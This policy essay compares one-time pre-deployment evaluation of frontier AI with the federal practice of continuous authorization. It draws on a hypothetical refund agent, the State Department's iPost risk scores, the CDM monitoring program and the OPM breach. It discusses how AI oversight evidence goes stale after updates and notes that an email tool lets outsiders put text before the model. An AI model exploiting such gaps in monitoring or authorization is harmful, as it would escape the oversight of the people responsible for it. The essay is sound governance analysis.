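# Continuous authorization versus one-time pre-deployment evaluation for frontier AI systems

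## What it means to authorize a system, to monitor it and to evaluate it

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities and behavior before its developer releases it. It is the main check on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, and is usually done once per model. Continuous authorization comes from US government computer security, where a senior official must approve each system before an agency may run it. Agencies have been trying to base that approval on ongoing evidence about the running system instead of an expiry date. Both practices are meant to determine whether a system is safe enough to use, but they differ in how long that decision is supposed to last.

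In a hypothetical case, a retailer tests an AI agent that handles refunds in January. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools with limited human involvement in each step. This one can look up orders and refund customers' cards. The retailer runs 299 test requests, some of them fraudulent, and the agent makes no improper refund. By June, the developer has updated the underlying model, the retailer has added tools that issue store credit and read customers' email, and the agent serves many more people. What does the January result still show about the agent?

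Strictly, the evaluation supports a claim only about the system as it was in January. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 299 trials that bound is 1%. For a bound of 0.1%, the retailer would have needed 2,995 clean trials. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives these figures and notes that they hold only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the agent works. By June they no longer do, so the 1% bound doesn't apply to the system now in use. No trial covered the store-credit tool, the email tool lets strangers put text in front of the model, and the new customers may ask for things that the first ones never did.

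Srivastava calls the thing under test the "configured system", meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, memory, safeguards and setting. The retailer deploys all of these, so evidence about the model alone covers only part of what customers use. Because the system includes more than the model, some of the January evidence may still hold after a model update. Suppose a check on the retailer's server blocks any card refund above $200, regardless of the model's output. A test of that check does not depend on the model, so its result still holds after the update. This reasoning does not extend to the store-credit tool if credits do not pass through the check.

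Srivastava proposes making this bookkeeping explicit by listing the components each piece of evidence depends on, and how critically. A major model update then voids evidence that depends critically on the model, requires a retest where the model is relevant but not critical, and calls for a quick human review where it is peripheral. In the worked example, which also uses a refund agent and made-up data, such an update voids one record, and the claim that rested on it returns to "unresolved". The proposal dates from November 2026, and nobody has yet validated it in practice. It relies on someone declaring the dependencies correctly, which seems hard when the agent runs on a language model, because one update can change how the agent uses every tool it has. It also leaves adopters to decide when many small updates add up to a large one. Still, it lets an evaluator check item by item which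 evidence an update may have made stale.

Someone then has to decide whether the remaining evidence is good enough to let the agent keep running. In federal IT practice, a named person makes that decision.

### How a federal authorization works

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision to let an IT system run and to accept its remaining security risk. The authorizing official is the government official who makes that decision and answers for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards agency, wrote the procedure that leads up to the decision. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) assigns every task in that procedure to a role.

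An ATO covers a system as used for a particular mission. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a hypothetical program manager who wants to field a commercial swarm of AI-enabled drones with Air Force, Army and Navy units. The official approves the swarm together with the people who operate it and the procedures they follow. Another unit using the same software for a different mission would need a separate ATO.

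NIST divides the work into seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. To prepare, the head of the agency and its chief information officer assign people to roles and decide how much risk the agency will tolerate. The authorizing official then sets the authorization boundary, which defines the hardware, software and connections that count as "the system".

The next three steps fall mostly to the system owner, the official responsible for the system. The owner first categorizes the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a failure or breach could do, and the authorizing official reviews the rating. The owner then selects security controls, which are technical or procedural safeguards from the federal catalog that the system must be shown to have, such as encryption or a written policy on who may log in. The catalog lists more than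 1,000 controls, and according to Carroll a military system usually has several hundred. A system can inherit some controls from shared services, such as an agency-wide firewall, whose providers are separately responsible for them. At this stage the owner also writes a plan for monitoring the controls later, and the authorizing official must approve the whole plan before work continues. The third step, implementation, means putting the controls in place and recording where the result departs from the plan. Contractors do much of this work.

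In the assess step, a control assessor checks whether each control is in place, operates as intended and produces the desired result. The authorizing official decides how independent of the system's builders the assessor must be. Carroll's imaginary assessor has one to two weeks to read the documents, interview staff and verify that the system is configured as documented. The assessor reports the weaknesses, the system's owner fixes what can be fixed immediately, and the rest goes into a "plan of action and milestones", a schedule of the remaining repairs.

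The authorizing official receives a package containing a summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and the repair schedule, and weighs the remaining risk against the value of the mission. A deputy may do nearly everything else in the official's name, but only the official can accept the risk and sign. An outside firm may carry out the assessment but can never issue the authorization to operate (ATO). The signed decision sets conditions and an end date, usually no more than three years away, and can list events that will trigger a new review. The conditions can be quite restrictive. NIST's examples include capping the number of users, adding extra logging, and allowing a system to run only long enough for a live test. If the official refuses, the system stays off, or stops if it is already running. The official can also rescind an approval later if the owner breaks its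 conditions.

An ATO therefore records that a particular person knowingly accepted a system's remaining risk. It does not certify that the system is safe, and NIST assumes that some risk always remains. Under the framework, the person who signs should control the system's budget or be responsible for the mission it serves, so that the same person answers for both the benefit and the risk. Carroll describes military authorizing officials differently, as people with no budget responsibility and no accountability for late delivery. Where that is so, the official has little reason to approve a system rather than ask for more evidence.

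The monitor step lasts for the life of the system. The owner tracks changes to the system and its surroundings, the assessor retests controls on a schedule, and the authorizing official checks that the owner is keeping to the conditions. For example, the *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2025) of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, has system owners review their controls every year and after any significant change, with a further review at least every three years for systems outside GSA's continuous monitoring program. How often controls are reviewed therefore depends partly on what counts as a significant change, which NIST defines as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". New software, new kinds of data or a new mission can qualify, but each organization sets its own criteria.

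The seven steps remain the civilian standard, but the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, is moving away from them. That month it announced its own five-phase "construct", built around constant monitoring and active defense.

### Monitoring, ongoing authorization and continuous authorization

Practitioners often confuse three ideas that should be kept separate. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025), from a working group at a nonprofit forum for government and industry, reports that people use "continuous authorization" and "ongoing authorization" interchangeably. The Defense Department's own documents describe something more specific.

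Continuous monitoring means collecting evidence about a running system, such as scan results, failed controls, alerts and logs, often enough to support risk decisions. Monitoring does not grant permission to operate the system. An agency could monitor a system well but let its approval lapse, or keep the approval in force for years without reading the alerts.

Under ongoing authorization, an official decides whether to keep or withdraw a system's approval based on monitoring evidence instead of a fixed expiry date. NIST allows a system to move to ongoing authorization only after it has passed a complete initial review and the agency has a monitoring program that covers the controls with enough rigor and at the planned frequency. The authorizing official then signs a new decision in which a review schedule replaces the end date. GSA's *Ongoing Authorization (OA) Program*, for instance, specifies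 "biannual" reviews. A newly discovered vulnerability, a rise in the number of failed controls or a change in the supply chain can trigger an earlier review. So can the arrival of a new authorizing official, who has to accept the risk afresh. After each review, the official either acknowledges that the risk is still acceptable or demands action, up to shutting the system down.

Several safeguards keep ongoing authorization from becoming an automatic renewal. Software cannot check every control, so people have to test the rest by hand. For moderate- and high-impact systems, whoever produces and analyzes the evidence must meet the agency's independence requirements. A breakdown in monitoring can alone be grounds for withdrawing the approval. NIST also has a separate procedure, reauthorization, for cases such as a breach, where the risk has risen above what the official accepted. Reauthorization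 can cover the whole system or only the part that the event affected.

Continuous authorization (cATO) is the Defense Department's form of ongoing authorization. It approves a team and its software pipeline, the chain of automated steps that builds the software, tests it and puts it into use. The team can then release updates without a new approval each time. According to the Defense Department's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, assessors examine the team's platform, processes and skills. ("DevSecOps" means running development, security and operations as one activity.) An applicant needs a current ATO with no finding rated "high" or "very high", live dashboards, and alerts that fire when the system crosses agreed thresholds. It also needs a penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break in, within 90 days and every year after that.

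The Defense Department's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), the memo that outlined these requirements, sets no expiry date for the approval, which lasts as long as the team maintains the required real-time picture of its risk. The department's chief information security officer grants a cATO at the request of the authorizing official and the security chief of the military component concerned. The underlying ATO stays in place, so a team that loses its cATO after an incident can fall back on the ordinary approval and its rules for changes.

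In the retailer example, monitoring would mean keeping the log that shows refunds to new accounts climbing in May. Under ongoing authorization, a named manager would read that log and decide whether the agent may continue operating. Continuous authorization would go further and approve the retailer's process for making changes, so the June model update could go live once it passed the agreed tests, without anyone approving it individually. This is attractive if updates arrive weekly, but the approval is only as good as the tests in the pipeline, and January's tests did not cover store credit.

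### Matching the terms

This vocabulary only partly fits AI practice. A control assessment starts from a list of safeguards and checks whether each one works. A pre-deployment evaluation mostly tests what a model can do if someone asks it to, such as help with a cyberattack, and how it behaves when its instructions conflict. AI developers use safeguards too, but there is no settled catalog of them. In August 2025, NIST invited comments on a concept paper for adapting its own controls to AI systems.

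The larger gap is in who decides whether a system is ready to use. When a federal agency buys a system from a vendor, a government official decides whether to run it. The company that builds a frontier model normally also decides whether it is ready. A customer that turns the model into an agent makes a second decision, often based only on the developer's published test results. The nearest federal equivalent is reciprocity, in which one authority accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. Under reciprocity, however, the second authority can read the full authorization package and must formally accept the risk of its own use.

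| Government IT term | Nearest AI counterpart | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| System within its authorization boundary | Configured system | Good, though many tests cover only the model |
| Security control | Safeguard, such as a content filter or a spending limit on an agent | Partial: no settled catalog |
| Control assessment | Pre-deployment evaluation | Partial: looks mainly at capabilities and behavior |
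| Authorization to operate | Developer's decision to release a model | Partial: the builder approves its own product |
| Authorizing official | Company executive or board | **No good counterpart**: no public official accepts the risk |
| Significant change | Material change: one large enough that earlier evidence no longer supports the approval | Partial: no common criteria |
| Continuous monitoring | Usage logs, misuse detection, incident reports | Partial: rarely linked to a formal approval |
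| Ongoing authorization | Repeat testing at the developer's discretion | **No good counterpart**: no standing approval to keep or withdraw |
| Continuous authorization | Developer's internal release process | **No good counterpart**: no outside authority approves the process |
| Reciprocity | Customer's reliance on the developer's test results | Partial: the customer seldom sees the full evidence |

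## 2002 to 2011: three-year accreditation and the State Department's daily risk scores

The federal approval procedure grew out of the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA). Tom Davis, its principal author in Congress, told a Senate hearing in 2009 that the government had no coordinated plan for dealing with cyberattacks when the Act passed (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *More Security, Less Waste*, 2010). Agencies needed to "walk before they could run", he said, so the law concentrated on getting procedures in place.

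Under the Act, every agency had to run an agency-wide security program and match its protections to the harm a breach could do. It had to test its safeguards at least once a year, or more often if the risk was high enough, then plan repairs and report the results. The agency's inspector general, an internal auditor, did a separate yearly review. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, oversaw all this. Federal regulation also required an official to reapprove each system every three years.

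At the time, agencies called this process "certification and accreditation". Certification was the assessment of the controls, and accreditation was what agencies now call authorization. As today, the core of the package behind the decision was a security plan, an assessment report and a repair schedule. One State Department package covered OpenNet, the global unclassified network that links embassies with Washington. OpenNet had tens of thousands of computers and about 5,000 routers and switches.

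### What State paid for its paperwork

The State Department's first round of accreditation lasted from May 2003 to September 2004. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2005), a team of 155 people reviewed all the department's computer systems for about half the $62 million OMB had estimated. About 80 people stayed on to keep the approvals current.

By 2009, State had 95,000 pages of these reports. John Streufert, the department's chief information security officer, put the cost at $1,400 a page, or about $130 million over six years, and said that much of the information was out of date by the time the reports were ready. Route Fifty, a government news site, reported the figures from a conference talk. At the Senate hearing that year, Senator Tom Carper said three years of State's reports had cost $38 million. Six years at that rate would come to $76 million, so the two totals probably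 count different things. Carper put the government-wide cost of certification and accreditation at $1.3 billion a year, and complained that OMB didn't track what agencies spent on security or whether the spending improved it.

State had evidence that even a thorough accreditation report would soon be out of date. It compared two full scans of its network's configuration, taken 15 days apart, and found 150 to 200 significant software changes a week, or about 24,000 over a three-year cycle. The department gave these figures in its reply to *Information Security* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines agencies for Congress.

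### Accredited systems and letter grades

Washington judged agencies partly by whether they had accredited their systems and by the letter grade that Congress gave them each year. In 2004, the State Department met OMB's deadline for accrediting its major systems, but its grade that year was at best a D-. It received four Fs and one D- in the first five years of congressional grading, which began in 2002.

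One reason is that the accreditation measure counted signatures. An official could accredit a weak system by accepting its risk, and it then counted the same as a strong one. Jane Norris, who held the security post in 2005, conceded to the Foreign Service Journal that the work could look like a "paperwork exercise", and added that some agencies might be meeting OMB's requirements while glossing over their vulnerabilities.

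The letter grades had a different weakness. They went to senior technical managers in Washington, but the people who could fix most of the problems worked at embassies, consulates and other sites. An administrator in a consulate could not tell from an F for the whole department what to repair first. Davis suggested measuring how quickly agencies acted, such as the time between a break-in and its detection, or between the release of a security patch and its installation. State instead counted the weaknesses on each computer.

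### How iPost scored a computer

The department's penetration tests had shown that 80 percent of successful attacks used known vulnerabilities. Streufert's office directly controlled very little of State's software and equipment, so local administrators would have to fix these vulnerabilities. In July 2008, State began grading its sites through iPost, a custom monitoring application. By State's account, a similar effort at the US Agency for International Development in 2003 had removed two-thirds of the measured risk in six months.

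iPost collected data from three main sources: Active Directory, Microsoft's register of users and computers; Systems Management Server, which installs software and patches; and scanners that look for known flaws and unsafe settings. It turned each weakness into points, with more points meaning more risk. Administrators could see the points for every computer in their care, along with advice on how to reduce them. State recalculated the scores daily, and senior managers received a letter grade for their organization every month.

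State recalculated its risk scores every day, but part of a day's score could rest on a scan from the previous week or earlier. Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*, told a House subcommittee that State scanned every computer and server at least every 36 hours on eight security factors, and twice a month for safe configurations. But the iPost documentation called for vulnerability scans only every seven days, and State later told GAO that its automatic scans ran every one to 15 days.

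GAO's audit lists iPost's ten scoring components and their rules as of August 2010. For the first component, State used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale that rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. It cubed each rating and divided the result by 100, so a 10 stayed at 10, an 8 became 5.12 and a 4 became 0.64. State considered one flaw rated 8 far more dangerous than two rated 4, but without this step they would have counted the same. The table applies the rules to an imaginary computer at an embassy.

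| Component | Scoring rule | Imaginary computer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Severity cubed, divided by 100, then added up | Three flaws, rated 10, 8 and 4 | 15.76 |
| Missing patches | 3 (low risk), 6 (medium), 9 (high) or 10 (critical) each | One critical, one medium | 16.00 |
| Unsafe settings | 0.43 to 0.9 for each failed check | Five failures at 0.5 | 2.50 |
| Old antivirus file | 6 a day after a six-day grace period | Three days past the grace period | 18.00 |
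| Standard software | 5 for each missing or unapproved version | One missing program | 5.00 |
| User passwords | 1 for each day past 60; 200 if no reset date exists; 5 extra if set never to expire | Counted per user account, not per computer | – |
| Computer password | 1 for each day past 35 | 45 days old | 10.00 |
| Management software not reporting properly | 100, plus 10 a day, after a grace period of 5 to 30 days | Reporting normally | 0 |
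| Missed vulnerability scans | 5 after 15 days, then 1 for every further 7 days | Scanned on time | 0 |
| Missed settings scans | 5 after 30 days, then 1 for every further 15 days | Scanned on time | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **67.26** |

The administrator can use this as a work list. Updating the antivirus file removes 18 points immediately. Installing the two patches removes another 16 and probably some of the vulnerability points, since a missing patch often leaves a known flaw open.

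The total is harder to interpret as a measure of risk. An antivirus file two days past its grace period added 12 points, more than the most severe vulnerability on the scale. Missing data could also lower a computer's score. When scans missed a computer, iPost kept the old results until they were too old to be useful, then deleted them and added points for not reporting. If iPost deleted the vulnerability results here, the computer would lose 15.76 points and gain 5, so its score would fall to 56.50 with every flaw still in place. The penalty would match the deleted points only after about three months without a scan.

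The scoring rules were also inconsistent in places. One State guide started counting the age of a computer's password at 30 days instead of 35, which would add five points in this example. GAO also found three different point ranges for unsafe settings in State's documents and screens.

### From computers to grades

To grade a site, State divided its total points by its number of computers, so that a large embassy and a small consulate could be compared. At first, an average of 40 points or less earned an A+. State admitted that this was not a good score, since 40 points is equivalent to four vulnerabilities of the highest severity on every computer. It set the standard low on purpose, arguing that if every site had started with a D or an F, managers would not have seen that success was possible, and the competition that drove improvement would never have started.

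But an average can hide severe flaws. Suppose an embassy has 200 computers: 50 are as bad as the one in the table, and 150 score 20 points each. The average, excluding user accounts, is about 32. That would have been an A+ on the original scale, even though a quarter of the computers have a flaw of the highest severity.

Missed scans could also account for much of a site's score. GAO reproduced a sample iPost report for a site that averaged 24.3 points and ranked 181st of 464. More than twice as many points came from missed scans (about 7) as from vulnerabilities the scans had found, so the site's manager knew less about the state of the computers than the single score suggested.

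State was supposed to send a warning letter to any site graded C- or below for three months in a row. Between April 2009 and March 2010, 62 of 483 sites got one. GAO found that State had failed to send letters to six more sites, and that 33 of the 62 should have received at least one more warning.

### What the 90 percent claim meant

Streufert told the House subcommittee that measured risk on State's main unclassified network had fallen by nearly 90 percent at overseas sites and 89 percent at domestic ones in the year to July 2009. Route Fifty's *State at odds with GAO over its pioneering security system* described this as a cut in vulnerabilities of nearly 90 percent, which is a different claim. Because State cubed the severity ratings, a computer with one flaw rated 10 and four rated 3 had 11.08 vulnerability points. Fixing the worst flaw would cut those points by 90 percent but leave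 four of the five flaws. It makes sense to fix the worst flaws first, but the reported percentages measure risk points, including points from components other than vulnerabilities.

A site's risk score could also fall without anyone fixing anything. If local staff could not repair a problem, State could grant an exception and move the points to the office that could. In March 2009, for example, it shifted 250 points from embassies and consulates to headquarters, because an administrative program supplied by headquarters relied on a version of Java that was two generations old. This was fair to the embassies and put pressure on headquarters, but it lowered the embassies' scores before anyone had updated the program. State also adjusted scores when a new scanner rated flaws differently from the old one, and it sometimes moved responsibility for overseas computers to domestic units. GAO warned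 managers against assuming that a lower score always meant less risk.

The data had large gaps. GAO checked 120 weekly vulnerability scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010. Only 7 percent of the scans reached every Windows computer at the site, and 28 percent reached fewer than 40 percent of the computers. At ten of the sites, State scanned no computers in at least one week and did not reschedule the scan. The scanner missed computers that were switched off, and sometimes it had the wrong address range or lacked the necessary permissions.

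Other errors raised scores instead. At six sites, iPost added points for missing scans that had in fact taken place, because uploads were slow. The number of computers in department-wide reports ranged from about 84,000 to 121,000. The same total points would give an average score 44 percent higher with the lower count than with the higher one.

iPost also left out much of the network. It covered only computers running Windows, not routers, switches, firewalls, mainframes or databases. Nor did it cover safeguards such as physical security and contingency planning. State had started with what its existing tools could measure, which let it launch quickly with limited resources. This seems a reasonable way to begin, but it meant that a site's grade reflected the risks that were easiest to count.

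GAO's other main objection was to the weights. Risk normally depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, but State could not show how far it had considered either when it set the points. Minutes of the working groups did not make this clear, and officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered these factors. The public severity scale allows an agency to adjust ratings for its own circumstances, such as the importance of a particular server. State applied its cubing formula instead, so a flaw earned the same points on a receptionist's computer as on a critical server.

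### What iPost changed

The fall in scores was still meaningful. State checked its Windows computers far more often than every three years, and GAO concluded that officials were finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster than before. The system also let headquarters redirect effort in an emergency. After Google disclosed the "Operation Aurora" attacks in January 2010, State had to install an urgent browser patch on 94,200 workstations and set aside its usual point scale to give the patch a special threat rating.

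The people who used iPost mostly liked it, though the evidence is limited. GAO sent a questionnaire to 73 of the 491 units in iPost and got 40 responses, and the sample was not designed to represent the whole department. Of the 40, 31 looked at iPost at least weekly, and 32 found the scores for individual vulnerabilities very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix. Only 22 said the same of their site's ranking against others, and seven found the ranking no help at all.

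The grades clearly influenced behavior, including when people stopped working on vulnerabilities. One official told GAO that the letter grade helped in deciding whether to fix vulnerabilities or, if the site already had an A, turn to other work. By late 2009, a disproportionate number of sites had As and Bs, and Streufert testified in March 2010 that scores had been fairly stable since the previous July. State then began raising its standards in six steps, to make each grade three times harder to earn. By July 2010, the total reduction in measured risk had risen from 89 to 93 percent, eliminating about a third of the remaining points. Administrators seem to have worked until they reached a good grade, then resumed when State raised its standards.

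The fall in risk points doesn't show whether attackers found State harder to break into. The department recorded 2,104 attack incidents in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first half of 2010 alone. That increase could reflect more attacks or better detection, so it doesn't show that iPost failed, but it also provides no evidence that successful attacks became rarer.

The claimed savings are harder still to assess. Streufert said that continuously updated security data had cut the cost of certification and accreditation by 62 percent. But GAO found that State did not use iPost's results to update OpenNet's security plan, assessment report or repair schedule. State may have saved money by writing fewer or shorter reports, but at least for OpenNet, the monitoring data had not replaced those documents in serving their intended purpose.

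### State's dispute with GAO

GAO made seven recommendations. State accepted two, agreeing to warn managers of low-scoring sites consistently and to write a strategy for continuous monitoring. It agreed in part to check iPost's data more systematically and to document and test changes to the program. It rejected the other three, which were to put iPost's results into the key security documents, to document its checks on data quality, and to name the person responsible for each site.

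State broadly argued that GAO was asking for more of the paperwork iPost was supposed to replace. With thousands of software changes a year, the department said, reports on a three-year cycle were out of date before anyone could put them in binders. It also called covering every area of security "impossible and impracticable" and said the rules required only adequate security. GAO replied that it had never asked State to monitor everything, but that the score omitted too much to serve as a complete view of the department's risk.

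The State Department had good reason to object to long reports that nobody could keep current, but less reason to go without the records that would have made its scores trustworthy. It had no written test plan for new versions of iPost and had not documented any check that the scoring software followed the stated rules. It also saw no need to name the people responsible for each site, but when GAO tried to identify them, the department gave wrong information for several units.

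The most important disagreement was about who accepted the remaining risk. State had granted some exceptions for a year or more without entering them in a repair schedule. Moving the points to another office did not mean that the authorizing official had decided the department could accept the weakness. GAO insisted that monitoring could not replace this decision. Streufert did not claim that it could, and told outside audiences that iPost was not meant to replace accreditation entirely.

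By then, iPost had become a model for others. The National Security Agency gave the team an award in 2009, and the Department of Homeland Security based its proposed design for government-wide monitoring partly on State's work.

### What auditors found later

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of State Information Security Program* (2012) shows how much the scores had left out. The department had installed critical patches late on 14 of the 15 OpenNet systems the auditors tested. iPost still had no results from routers, firewalls or Oracle databases, the type of database State used most. Of 121,702 active accounts on OpenNet, 19,335 were set not to require a password. The scoring rules of August 2010 assigned risk points for old passwords but had no specific penalty for accounts that didn't require a password.

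The department had improved in some areas. Of 384 former employees, the auditors found only five whose accounts State had closed too late. In August 2012, the department also completed the monitoring strategy that GAO had recommended, but it had not yet put the supporting processes in place. It had fixed only four of the 19 problems from the previous year's audit. The auditors judged that the weaknesses, together with those in a related audit, amounted to a "significant deficiency" in the department's overall security.

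The share of systems with a valid authorization, the old measure, had fallen sharply by the time GAO returned. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that 276 of State's 494 information systems had no authorization to operate in June 2021, including 15 that the department classed as "high value assets". State's playbook called for disconnecting any system without an authorization, but all 276 were critical to its missions. Officials blamed shortages of money and skilled staff, the pandemic, and bureaus that put other work first. They later told GAO that about 72 percent of systems had authorizations, but did not provide evidence that GAO could verify.

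iPost was still running in 2023, and State still used it to monitor vulnerabilities on OpenNet. Monitoring of the department as a whole remained incomplete, partly because bureaus bought and managed much of their own equipment and the central IT office could not always get access to it. Of seven systems whose security plans GAO examined, three took their monitoring schedule from iPost and the other four had no minimum frequency. State had assessed cybersecurity risk for only three of the 31 bureaus that owned systems.

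GAO also counted 23,689 hardware systems and 3,102 operating system installations that had reached the end of their supported life. Support for some of the operating systems had ended more than 13 years earlier, at about the time State was reporting a 93 percent reduction in measured risk. The department accepted all 15 of GAO's recommendations.

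## 2010 to 2021: continuous monitoring across the government

In February 2010, while State was still adjusting iPost, NIST made monitoring part of the standard federal procedure, as the last step of its revised Risk Management Framework. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), usually known as SP 800-137, followed in September 2011 and explained how to build a monitoring program. An agency starts from the risk it is willing to tolerate, then chooses what to measure and how often. It collects and analyzes the data, responds to what it finds, and revises the program as it learns. NIST defined "continuous" loosely enough to cover both daily server scans and a yearly review of a written policy.

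An agency can have every safeguard in place and still have an intruder on its network. The security blog post *Control "Monitoring" is Not Threat Monitoring* (TaoSecurity, 2009) objected that, in a draft of the framework, NIST used "monitoring" to mean checking an agency's own safeguards, when the monitoring that mattered against modern attackers was watching for the attackers themselves.

### When monitoring could replace the three-year review

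OMB made the idea mandatory in November 2013. Its memo M-14-03, *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Burwell, 2013), told agencies to stop enforcing a "static, three-year reauthorization process". A monitoring program would meet the three-year requirement, set by an OMB circular in 2000, without a separate reauthorization.

An agency could drop the three-year review for a particular system only if the system had passed a full initial review, its monitoring program covered every control, and the authorizing official agreed. These conditions still govern ongoing authorization. OMB also told agencies to have all their systems properly authorized by May 30, 2014, before monitoring began, so agencies that had fallen behind on the old process had to catch up first.

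NIST published detailed guidance in June 2014, two months after OMB's deadline, in *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014). In one example, the official reviews high-impact systems weekly, moderate-impact systems every two weeks and low-impact systems monthly. For an official with 30 high-impact systems, this means 1,560 reviews a year, compared with ten under a three-year cycle. Reviews on this scale are possible only if software gathers most of the evidence and the official reads a short summary. NIST therefore warned that the change would not be practical without substantial automation, and suggested starting with low-impact systems.

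Agencies were slow to make the change. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reported that some agency technology and security chiefs were holding on to the old process. They had some reason to be cautious, because OMB expected them to pay for monitoring largely out of their existing budgets and to finish by September 2017, with help from a new program at the Department of Homeland Security.

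### How Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation works

Homeland Security created that program, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), in 2012, and the government awarded the first contracts for its tools in August 2013. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, now runs it. Contractors called integrators install the tools. Homeland Security pays for the initial installation, and each agency pays to keep the tools running.

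Suppose an employee connects a laptop with an outdated browser to an agency's network. CDM is designed to handle it in four stages:

1. **Sensors.** One tool detects the laptop and gives it an identifier. Others list its software, read its security settings and look for known vulnerabilities.
2. **Comparison.** A collection point compares these results with what the agency expects. It checks whether the laptop belongs to an authorized system, for example, and whether its settings match federal benchmarks.
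3. **Agency dashboard.** The agency's staff see the outdated browser, along with an alert if it is critical. The dashboard also calculates risk scores.
4. **Federal dashboard.** CISA receives a summary for the whole agency, which it can compare with those of other agencies.

The score is called AWARE, for Agency-Wide Adaptive Risk Enumeration. Like iPost, it combines vulnerabilities and unsafe settings, and it also counts unauthorized hardware. The score for each vulnerability depends on the type of flaw, how long it has existed, the harm it could do and whether it is on a high-impact system. GAO had criticized iPost for leaving out that last factor.

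Managing hardware, software, settings and vulnerabilities was the first of four areas. The others cover who has access to the network, what is happening on it, and how the agency protects its data. Even completing the first area would not have given officials enough evidence to make an authorization decision. OMB warned in its 2013 memo that the dashboard data would not show whether all of a system's controls were effective.

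### What auditors found in the data

The program's early results fell well short of this design. GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020) examined the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. GAO chose them partly because they were further along than similar agencies in acquiring the tools, so they were not obviously weak examples. However, three agencies cannot represent the whole government.

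| | FAA | Indian Health Service | Small Business Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware linked to the systems it supports | For 6 of about 12 planned systems | Not in the CDM tools | Partly |
| Software inventory | Working | Working | None: the tools made devices crash |
| Settings compared with federal benchmarks | 14 of 19 operating systems | No | Yes |
| Date of each repair recorded | No | No | No |
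| Dashboard used for security decisions | No | No | No |

The most basic problem was counting devices. At one agency, the tools gave at least two identifiers to about 40 percent of the devices in one part of its network. If an agency has 1,000 computers and 400 of them appear twice, its dashboard will show 1,400. If 200 of the real computers, or 20 percent, lack an important patch, the dashboard could show anything from 14 to 29 percent, depending on how many of them appear twice. Because the AWARE scores and several figures agencies reported to OMB and Congress relied on the same device data, GAO concluded that the scores of all three agencies were inaccurate.

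The tools were still useful. All three agencies said they could track hardware better than before, and they had found devices they did not know were on their networks. The Indian Health Service also used individual CDM tools to make decisions about risk. But staff did not rely on the combined data on the dashboards, mainly because its quality was poor.

Homeland Security also had trouble monitoring its own networks. It spent $180 million on the effort between 2013 and 2020, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation Program* (2021). The department first tried to make all its component agencies use the same tools, as OMB had recommended, so that their data would be compatible. Many wanted to keep the tools they had, and the department did not make them switch. A contractor finished a first dashboard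 for $38 million, but it crashed shortly after deployment, and the department never found the cause and could not recover it.

In 2019 the department let its components choose their own tools, which increased cooperation but made the data harder to combine. By March 2020 the new dashboard held 40 percent of the required data on hardware, 24 percent on software, 18 percent on settings and 16 percent on vulnerabilities. The department's deadline for the full program had moved from 2017 to 2022.

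The DHS Office of Inspector General also tested the servers and databases that ran the monitoring. It found three critical and eight high-risk kinds of vulnerability, including an easily guessed database password. Staff did not know whether the monitoring contractor or the data center was supposed to patch the databases. The monitoring system needed to be secured as carefully as the systems it monitored, particularly since it held a list of their weaknesses.

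In early 2020, Homeland Security estimated that the government-wide program would cost $10.9 billion through 2031, including what agencies would pay to run the tools. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) concluded that CDM had met two of its four goals, reducing agencies' exposure to known weaknesses and improving their response to incidents. Of 23 large civilian agencies, 22 said the program had helped reduce their exposure and 14 said it had improved their response. These are the opinions of the officials who run the program at each agency, and they do not show how many attacks CDM prevented, so it is difficult to judge whether the program is good value.

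The data problems had also persisted. Homeland Security had carried out all six of GAO's recommendations from 2020, yet 16 of the 23 agencies still reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Seven agencies had to correct CDM data by hand for their annual security reports, three of them every time. Thirteen complained of rising running costs. CISA told GAO that improving data quality was a daily responsibility with no end date, which seems right because networks change every day. Any monitoring program therefore needs a permanent budget for checking its data.

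### The breach at the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, held the files from background investigations for security clearances. Attackers compromised sensitive data on more than 22 million people in two breaches that OPM detected in 2014 and 2015, according to the Reuters article *U.S. personnel management hack preventable, congressional probe finds* (Volz, 2016).

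Many people connected the breach with OPM's expired authorizations. In June 2015 Michael Esser, the agency's assistant inspector general for audits, told a House committee that 21 of OPM's 47 major systems had been due for authorization in fiscal year 2014, and that the agency had not authorized 11 of those on time (*Statement of Michael R. Esser*, 2015). Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM operated itself. Two others belonged to the office responsible for background investigations.

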